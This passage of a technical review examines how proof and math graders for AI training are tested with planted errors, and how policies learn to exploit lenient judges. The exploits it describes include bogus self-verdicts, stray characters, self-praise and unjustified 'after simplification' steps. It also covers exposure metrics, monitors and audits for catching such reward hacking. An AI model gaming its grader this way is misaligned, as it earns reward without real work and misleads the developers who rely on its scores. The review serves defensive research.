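The new second step doesn't follow, because two even numbers can have a product such as 2 × 6 = 12. But the step's conclusion and the theorem are both still true, so a judge may supply the missing fact itself and accept the proof.

Detection is the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects. Localization also requires the grader to name the faulty step, here step 2. The unaltered proofs matter just as much, because a grader that rejects everything has perfect detection. And if the grader rejects both versions of a proof, the reason is probably something other than the planted flaw.

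Confirming that the altered proof is wrong can be difficult. Some experts would call the gap in step 2 a small omission, so the tester has to decide beforehand how a grader should treat it. Other edits leave the proof correct, for instance by weakening a bound that the rest of the proof never needed in full. Lean can check formal proofs, but an expert has to check proofs in ordinary language.

### Theoria and unstated assumptions

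Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a checker designed to expose gaps like the one in step 2. A model first rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Every move to a new state needs one of three justifications: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A judge that specializes in that kind of justification then checks this condition:

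$$\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i) \subseteq L(e_i)$$

Here Δ is the set of all changes between one state and the next, and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the stated evidence eᵢ permits. The judge must reject a step if Δ contains any change outside L(eᵢ), even if the new state is true.

In the example, the state before the flawed conclusion would include the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are even, and the next state would add that 8 divides their product. Evenness alone proves only that 4 divides the product, so the judge should reject the move.

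Another judge compares the first state with the problem, because a proof could otherwise add an assumption there without justifying it. To limit false rejections, a filter can overrule a judge only if all of the judge's objections are pedantic.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 machine-written arguments, each with one planted error, from 15 fields including mathematics, biology and economics. GPT-5.5 with web search judged the arguments both step by step in Theoria's format and in a single reading of the whole argument.

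| Planted error | Number | Caught by Theoria | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Theoria's whole advantage came from catching hidden premises and fabricated citations, as its developers had predicted. An unstated assumption is easy to overlook until something makes it explicit, whereas a wrong number is visible in any format. Theoria alone missed five errors, and the two methods together still missed four.

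Overall false-acceptance rates understate the risk in training, because a policy can learn to make the errors a grader most often accepts. The rate for the worst error category is a better guide. If a policy learned to make only hidden-premise errors, the whole-proof judge's false-acceptance rate would rise from 17% to 38%, and Theoria's from 5% to 9%.

False rejections are harder to assess. The test included 15 unaltered arguments, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no result for them. In a smaller test with hand-made errors, neither method rejected any of six correct proofs. This is weak evidence because a grader that rejects a third of correct proofs would still pass all six about 9% of the time. In a separate test on expert-level questions, Theoria declined to certify 58 of the 155 problems that its solver had answered correctly, so its strictness may lead it to reject many sound solutions.

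### Reassuring comments and long wrong proofs

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell a correct Lean proof from a wrong one. Lean can already check this without a judge, but the aim was to find judges that could one day give partial credit for failed proofs. The results may not carry over to proofs in ordinary language.

The benchmark has 50 pairs of proofs for each of five kinds of flaw:

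- Small edits change one detail, such as which assumption a step uses.
- Reassuring comments explain the flawed steps of a failed proof as if they were right.
- Python code replaces the Lean proof.
- Typical mistakes include choosing the wrong lemma or proof command.
- Long wrong proofs combine many techniques and intermediate lemmas to look sophisticated.

Lean confirmed that the correct proofs passed and the wrong ones failed, except for the Python code, which isn't Lean. A judge scored only if it chose the correct proof when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

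| Judge | Python | Comments | Small edits | Long wrong proofs | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 52% | 46% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 46% |
| Selene-1-70B | 96% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 100% | 34% | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 96% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 8% |

The last three judges were trained specifically to compare responses. They were excellent at noticing Python code but terrible at rejecting long wrong proofs, so a test with only easy flaws would have greatly overstated their ability. Across the whole benchmark, RISE-Judge-7B consistently chose the wrong proof in about 40% of pairs, so inconsistent guessing doesn't explain all their failures. If judges of ordinary proofs have the same trouble with long wrong proofs, they would reward the kind of padding that spread through the M2 run.

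Claude Opus 4.5 did better on long wrong proofs than on small edits, but it had helped create the flawed material, which may have made the flaws easier for it to recognize.

The benchmark can't show how much the reassuring comments misled the judges, because the judges never saw the same proofs without them. The wrong proofs in that group were real failed attempts by theorem-proving models. Judging each proof with and without its comments would be easy, and the same test would be useful for ordinary proofs.

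### Do graders miss more in longer proofs?

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered one line in each of a set of published proofs. Typical edits replaced "closed interval" with "open interval" or x² with x³. Models then had to decide whether the proof was correct and, if not, name the faulty line. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer.

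Overlooking the altered lines explains only part of the models' decline in accuracy on longer proofs. Accuracy also dropped abruptly with length on unaltered proofs, where the right response was that there was no error. Without the unaltered proofs, the whole decline would have looked like missed errors. Some of the errors the models reported in these proofs may have been real, because the source material is noisy. The models may also have invented errors, and a longer proof gives them more lines to object to.

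The paper tested models that are now old, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and no one seems to have repeated the test with current ones. GPT-5.5 caught 83% of the errors in the Theoria test when it read each argument whole, but those results aren't broken down by length.

The surrounding text seems to make errors harder to notice. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models' proofs often contain false inferences that the same models reject in isolation. These proofs were in a simple formal language, but the result supports giving a judge one step at a time.

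### How many points should a planted error cost?

A grader that gives partial credit has to notice a flaw and decide how many points to deduct for it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* with 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They chose a target score for each solution, then planted errors that should reduce its score to that target under the marking scheme.

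Two experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. The team compared graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences most and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.76. With a reference solution and marking scheme, every ordinary judge stayed below 0.70, even after a majority vote over 16 runs. Without those materials, the best judge reached 0.53.

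Most of the judges examined in detail were too generous. With the standard prompt and 16 votes, Kimi K2.5's grades were too high by 2.15 points on average, Qwen3.5 27B's by 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.38, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were too low by 0.62.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the generosity with a method called MABGrader. The model argues for each possible score from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each argument is, returning most often to the promising scores. Gemini's average excess fell to 0.34 points, and its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Qwen's agreement also rose, from 0.30 to 0.57, but Qwen went from grading too generously to giving 0.98 points too few on average.

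### Training a grader on planted errors

Planted errors come with labels, so they are also an easy source of training data. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions. A second prompt checked whether the errors matched the intended deductions, and the model revised each solution until it passed this check twice in a row or the attempts ran out. In a sample of 50, the intended score was within one point of the experts' score 83% of the time. About one label in six was therefore off by at least two points, which is a lot of noise on a seven-point scale.

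The team fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on these solutions. The table shows their agreement with the correct scores, measured by kappa.

| Model | With reference and scheme, before | With reference and scheme, after | Without either, before | Without either, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Without a reference solution and marking scheme, both models remained close to chance. The training seems to have taught them to apply a marking scheme and give less extreme scores, but not to find errors on their own.

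Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show another way such training can fall short. They trained small models to solve multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then by the right step. They then gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error, to test whether the models would detect it.

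On Sudoku, a Qwen model detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors that a version of the same model had made naturally. On multiplication, a Gemma model detected 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, while Qwen detected 100% and 78%. The planted multiplication errors were realistic, since the program that planted them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors.

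Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's context matters as well as the error itself. A model makes its own errors where the wrong step looks plausible to it, but a planted error can appear anywhere. The models they studied were tiny and checked their own simple calculations, so the effect may be much weaker for a strong judge reading another model's proof. The effect is most worrying when the judge and the policy share a base model, because both may find the same wrong steps plausible.

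### Collecting errors that models make by themselves

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly relies on errors that models make on their own, rather than planting specific ones, and varies how the models write proofs. Four models worked on problems from several competitions, sometimes writing their own proofs and sometimes rephrasing known ones. In another method, closer to planting errors, the team hid key steps of a correct proof and had a model fill them in. On USAMO problems, DeepSeek-R1 produced 635 wrong proofs and 80 right ones this way.

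The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which proofs are wrong. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if five judgments from three models agreed on it. They then had people check samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and discarded any combination where people disagreed with the labels too often. They accepted 18 of the 30 combinations they audited, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final set has 20,904 examples. The audit took under 100 hours, while checking everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200.

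Training an 8-billion-parameter verifier on this set raised its accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8%. A 32-billion-parameter version went from 72.5% to 82.4%. When the team removed the variety of writing methods from the set, the smaller verifier scored 69.9%, slightly worse than before training. The reduced set also had only a third of the data, so the lack of variety may not fully explain the lower score.

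The smaller verifier would still be a poor source of reward. Its results by error type imply that training cut its false-acceptance rate from about 56% to 43%, while its false-rejection rate stayed near 10%. The labelling method may be partly responsible. It keeps a proof only if five judgments agree, which probably removes many of the proofs with subtle errors. If all five judgments miss an error, the proof enters the training set as correct unless a human audit catches it.

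### Do planted errors resemble the ones a policy would find?

The main objection to planted-error tests is that training selects errors differently. A planted flaw is usually local, and one person or model chose it. During training, the policy tries many arguments, and the scores reinforce whichever flaws the grader misses.

Theoria's results suggest that the difference could be large. On 185 expert-level questions, its solver gave 30 wrong answers according to the answer key. Theoria certified an answer to 8 of those 30 questions (27%), although it had accepted only 5% of the arguments with planted errors. Its advantage over simpler judges also disappeared. When each method certified 105 answers, 9 of Theoria's were wrong, compared with 8 and 7 for two models that only rated their confidence in each answer. This comparison is rough, because the questions asked for answers instead of proofs,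 Theoria could revise an answer before certifying it, and some entries in the answer key are disputable. But it shows that a clear advantage on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

Many natural errors also have no single wrong line. Most of the wrong AdvancedMathBench proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 made relatively few such errors in its own proofs, so a model may fail to catch errors that it rarely makes itself.

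Testers can plant flaws that are less local by deleting a case, proving only one direction of an equivalence, changing the meaning of a term halfway through, or replacing the central argument with "after simplification". The last would test for an exploit that the M2 policy used. But testers can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of.

Failing such a test therefore deserves more weight than passing it. If a grader accepts many proofs with a certain planted flaw, a policy that starts making that mistake will probably earn reward for it. A grader that catches every planted flaw may still have a weakness that the test didn't cover.

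### No direct evidence from training

No published experiment seems to have measured how well graders detect planted errors in proofs and then trained policies against those graders. Ulusan and colleagues call it an open question whether better scores on their benchmark lead to better training. Saldivar and Slivinski say they have not tested Theoria against a model optimized to fool it.

The closest evidence comes from the short-answer experiments, where a judge fine-tuned to reject misleading texts kept working throughout training runs in which the original judge often failed.

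A direct test would be to train the same policy against several graders that detect planted errors at different rates, and have experts mark its proofs throughout training. This would cost much more than a benchmark, but it could show whether a grader's detection rate on any kind of planted error predicts whether the policy learns to exploit it.

Until then, developers could make their tests more relevant by planting errors in the policy's own recent proofs. Experts would first have to confirm that the originals were correct, and those originals would serve as the unaltered proofs. Developers could repeat the test during training. If an unchanged grader catches fewer errors of the same kind in newer proofs on similar problems, the change in the policy's writing style is a likely cause.

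## Can exploitation be predicted before training or caught during it?

A test with planted errors can show that a grader accepts a certain flaw, but a policy can exploit that flaw only if it sometimes writes it. In experiments on short-answer mathematics, researchers could usually predict which exploit would spread first by measuring, before training, how often the policy wrote each flaw and how often the grader accepted it. Nobody seems to have tried this for proofs. During training, developers can have a better grader rescore some of the policy's work and use the results to correct the reward.

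### Exposure: how often an exploit will earn a reward

Lyu and colleagues define an exploit's exposure as how often the policy writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of attempts per training step, 256 in their experiments, gives the expected number of times the exploit is rewarded per step. Arunkumar and colleagues reached a similar view in their work on access decisions, where policies exploited a grader's leniency only when they could reach the behaviour it was lenient towards.

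The table shows two exploits from one of the runs, both of them self-verdicts.

| Text in place of an answer | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

In training, the claim about algorithms became established first, at step 60, although a test of the judge alone would suggest that the claim about theorems is the bigger danger.

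The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team studied 14 exploits, each a kind of text with no mathematical content. The original policy wrote such texts only 19 times in 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce them. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with exploits. They made three versions of the policy and rotated each exploit's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. This changed how often the policy wrote an exploit without changing how often the judge accepted it.

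The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. An exploit took hold in 12 runs, meaning that the share of test responses that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

| Basis for the prediction | First exploit named correctly |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 of 12 |
| How often the policy writes it | 2 of 12 |

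No exploit with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in these runs. The team set this threshold using four of the judges. In eight of nine runs with the other three judges, it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur. Exploits with twice as many expected rewards per step took hold about twice as fast.

Exposure also helps explain why policies exploited the fine-tuned R1-Distill verifier more than the less accurate model it came from. The starting policies were the same, but the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

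### Predictions recorded before training

The team also recorded its predictions before ten further runs. In six of them, the fine-tuning data contained only two exploits, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure predicted one exploit, while either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's writing rate predicted the other. The exploit predicted by exposure took hold all six times. It did so within the predicted range of steps each time, but the ranges were wide (one prediction was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153).

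In the other four runs, a rule blocked one exploit, as a developer might patch a known weakness. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit to emerge in three of the four runs, while the judge's acceptance rate predicted it in none. Blocking the exploit that had taken hold in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other, before a different exploit took hold. Patching weaknesses one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if several exploits have high exposure.

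Exposure predicts only which exploit takes over first. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the losing exploit later replaced the winner because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, an attempt earns a positive advantage only by scoring higher than that exploit. In a long run, developers should therefore also worry about exploits that the policy rarely writes but the judge nearly always accepts.

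### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the original policy. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

One reason is that GRPO gives rare acceptances larger advantages. In a group of eight, a lone accepted attempt gets 2.47, but if the judge accepts six attempts, each of them gets only 0.54. (These figures use G−1 when computing the spread.)

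The judge also has to accept an exploit more often than the policy's ordinary attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An exploit that the judge accepts half the time beats the average on hard problems but falls below it on easy ones, where training would discourage it. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

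Proof training usually concentrates on problems that the policy seldom solves, where exploiting the grader raises reward the most. QED-Nano dropped problems that the policy never solves, which removes the worst cases but leaves other difficult problems in the training set.

### Could developers measure exposure for proofs?

These results come from one small policy on problems with whole-number answers, and the researchers had put the exploits into the training data. Simple rules could recognize all 14 exploits, but they can't recognize a proof that skips its hardest step.

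A developer could have experts mark a sample of the starting policy's proofs, sort the errors by type and count how often the grader accepts each type. However, a small sample could miss errors that are rare but still matter. With 2,048 proofs per training step, an error that appears in 0.2% of proofs and fools the grader half the time earns about two rewards per step. That is close to the level at which exploits took hold in the short-answer runs, although the threshold may differ for proofs. An expert who read 200 proofs would have a 67% chance of seeing no example of this error. Lyu and colleagues used at least 4,000 responses to measure how often each policy wrote each exploit, and an expert would take far longer than a program to sort that many.

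The training set-up also affects the timing of exploitation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied programming tasks with deliberate loopholes and found that policies that exploited the loopholes more often at the start did not always reach heavy exploitation sooner. This doesn't contradict the exposure results, because those compare exploits within one run, while *SimHack* compares different policies and training plans.

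Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 600-million-parameter model, then used it to predict when exploits would make up half the attempts of a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Using the simulator to order the training problems let the policy train for almost twice as long before exploitation dominated. More attempts per problem brought on exploitation in fewer steps, which may be a drawback of pairing a strict grader with larger groups of attempts. But the simulator needs every attempt labelled as correct, exploitative or neither, which for proofs would already require a reliable grader.

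### Does the judge's ability matter, or its lead over the policy?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a judge is safe from exploitation when it is much stronger than the policy, using grade-school arithmetic. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, as in many proof graders. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges from several model families in 12 combinations.

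The table shows the results of training the smaller policy against Qwen2.5 judges. An answer counts as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

Larger judges resisted exploitation better within each model family, but size predicted resistance poorly across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge ended up accepting 47% of the small policy's wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%.

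To test whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge, about six times the size of its policy, with a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its own. The smaller judge was substantially exploited after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger one, even though its lead in size was slightly greater. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but with only 12 combinations Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about policies that become more capable than their judge.

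The policies became more convincing but not clearly more accurate. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain.

### The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions

Wang and a language model examined 220 accepted answers that had been counted as wrong. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, a miscalculation in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. A few were correct, but the answer checker had misread them. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 out of 1 to a response that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

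The accepted wrong answers were also no longer than the rejected ones in almost every combination. A monitor that tracks length and stock phrases could have caught the changes in M2's proofs, but it would probably have missed these answers. The equivalent in a proof would be a false lemma stated in normal language.

This may also explain why accuracy was a useful guide in Wang's runs but not in the exposure experiments. Wang's judges were generally exploited less if they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The policies in those runs exploited ordinary mistakes of the kind an accuracy test covers, while Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited strange texts that such a test leaves out. Because a proof policy could find either kind of weakness, a developer needs to test a grader on strange texts as well as measure its accuracy.

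Training against a weak judge can also leave a policy worse than it was before training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on problems whose answers are expressions such as matrices and equations. The policy's average benchmark score fell from 13.3 to 9.5 with a small fine-tuned verifier as the judge, but rose to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. On a set of disputed answers, the small verifier had agreed with people 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 95%, so a modest difference in judge accuracy preceded a very large difference in training results.

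### Comparing two graders during training

The basic monitor compares two graders' scores on the same proofs. Every 10 or 25 steps, the developer gives a sample of the policy's current proofs to a second grader that never supplies the reward. Real improvement should raise both scores, so if only the training grader's score rises, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that grader. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot training, recommends a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against.

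The change in the gap between two graders is more informative than its size at any one moment, because the graders may disagree from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues accounted for this by examining only criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. A sample of proofs should include many with high training scores, because training reinforces those.

The second grader should come from a different model family, though this is only a partial safeguard. Wang gave a small Llama model wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. The Llama model rarely accepted the answers that had fooled the weakest judge, but it sometimes accepted those that had fooled the two stronger ones.

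Some exploits that fool the training judge also fool another judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training on open-ended tasks in which a separate "gold-standard judge" gave the policies increasingly high scores, with a rapid rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. According to Wang, the policies succeeded partly by writing adversarial outputs. Comparing the two judges' scores would not have revealed the problem.

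Human spot checks cover this gap, and a small number can reveal a serious problem. If 20% of the accepted proofs are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Ruling out a problem takes a larger sample, since even if experts find no errors in 50 accepted proofs, nearly 6% of all accepted proofs could still be wrong. Having experts check 50 olympiad proofs every few steps would be impractical, so developers could use a model for frequent checks and experts for occasional ones, especially when the two scores diverge.

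### A judge with known biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when exploitation began or whether a monitor detected it in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment that gives the judge a known bias. One judge scores the response normally, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature, which can be certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Because the bonus is recorded separately, researchers can see exactly how much of the reward comes from it.

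Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following and health questions, with one bias per run. Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On health questions, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training without the bias raised the score to 47.4.

Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training. In that case, reinforcing good answers also reinforces the feature. For proofs, this suggests checking which stylistic features the policy's better proofs share, since a judge's bias toward those features may be the easiest to exploit.

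The team then tested whether an AI agent could tell from training logs when exploitation began. The agent saw the prompts, responses, total scores and grading criteria, but not the bonus. It compared early and late responses, guessed what the exploit was, measured how often that feature appeared and narrowed down when it had spread.

| Detector | Runs where it found exploitation | Average error in the starting step |
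|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code with an Opus model | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Monitor reading each step separately | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, for the runs it detected |

Comparing responses over time is an advantage because an individual response may look fine. However, all six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single bias with a visible feature. An agent could probably notice that more proofs use the phrase "after simplification", but it would have to check the mathematics to notice that more of them contain false lemmas.

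### Auditing where exploits pay most

A developer who can run a stronger check on only some attempts must choose which ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using programming tasks where a policy could pass a weak check by supplying its own test or changing the target number. About a quarter of the policy's attempts were already exploits when the experiments began.

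The method ranks groups of attempts by how many the weak check accepted. Starting with the groups that have the fewest acceptances, it audits every accepted attempt until the budget runs out. It starts with these groups because an exploit gets the largest advantage when few other attempts in its group pass.

The penalty for a caught exploit also matters. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and a group of 16 contains four exploits and 12 honest failures. Without an audit, each exploit has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. Changing the exploits' reward to 0 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 reverses the signs of the original advantages, so training makes the exploits less likely.

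In the main programming experiment, the team audited about a third of the accepted attempts, with the same penalty for every method.

| Audit method | Exploits in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest acceptances first | Close to 0% |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Individual attempts at random | 46% to 56% |
| No audits | 53% |

The targeted method also used about half as many strong checks as random auditing, because fewer attempts passed the weak check once exploits became rare. On the other task, a number puzzle, it came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by auditing every accepted attempt, with 28% as many checks. Random audits could also suppress exploits if the team scaled up each correction to make up for the unaudited attempts. But on the number puzzle, this scaling added noise and left accuracy 6 to 12 points below the targeted method's.

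Auditing 20% of accepted attempts nearly eliminated exploits in two runs from the same starting point as the main experiment, but at 10%, exploits still made up 40% and 45% of attempts near the end. In a pilot run that started later in training, exploits still made up 31% of attempts near the end even with a 20% audit. If a proof grader accepted 10% of 2,048 proofs per step, a 20% audit would require about 41 strong checks per step, which is feasible for a frontier model but not for human experts.

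Li and colleagues assumed that the strong check was reliable, which is a bigger assumption for proofs than for programs. Groups with few acceptances often come from hard problems, where a single accepted proof may be a rare success. If the stronger grader wrongly rejected that proof, the penalty would turn the largest positive advantage in the batch into an equally large negative one. A developer could require two strong graders to agree before applying the penalty.

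### Changing the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues propose a different use of audits, called projected audit correction. Let g be the change in the policy's parameters that raises the grader's acceptance rate fastest, and let h be the change that raises the probability of the wrong responses found by audits fastest. The method adds this correction to the ordinary update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g\right)$$

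The number λ sets the correction's strength. Subtracting h makes the audited errors less likely. The other term removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If wrong acceptances fall while the overall rate stays the same, correct acceptances must rise by the same amount.

The mathematical guarantee requires that audits cover essentially all of the policy's errors that the grader accepts, and that the correction outweigh the reward for those errors. It also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response and that updates are exact and very small. Real proof training does not fully meet any of these conditions, though auditing only some errors can work if correcting them also makes the others less likely.

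The team tested the method on a 500-million-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The improvement is large, but the case was very easy because the main exploit was always to copy the hint. Proofs can be wrong in many ways, so auditing a quarter of the accepted proofs might miss important errors.

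### Retraining the grader on the policy's current work

Audits don't fix the grader's weaknesses. To address them, a developer can collect the policy's recent outputs, have a stronger grader or experts label them, and train the next version of the grader on the labeled outputs, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested part of this idea on mathematics, physics and instruction following. They trained a judge on responses from the policy it would later grade, with labels from a stronger model or verifier. This judge produced better policies than either a judge trained on other models' responses or GPT-OSS-120B without further training. The result supports matching the judge to the policy, but because they trained the judge before the policy's reinforcement learning began, it doesn't show that repeated updates would prevent exploitation.

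*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's current behaviour. The survey still treats keeping judges reliable under continued training as an open problem.

Each grader update requires new labels, and the convincing wrong proofs that matter most take the most work to label. A new grader may also start accepting old exploits again, so developers should keep examples of those exploits in its training data and test it on separate ones. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. If the reward falls after an update, the policy may have gotten worse, or the new grader may have stopped accepting an exploit. Scoring a fixed set of older proofs with both versions would help show which happened.
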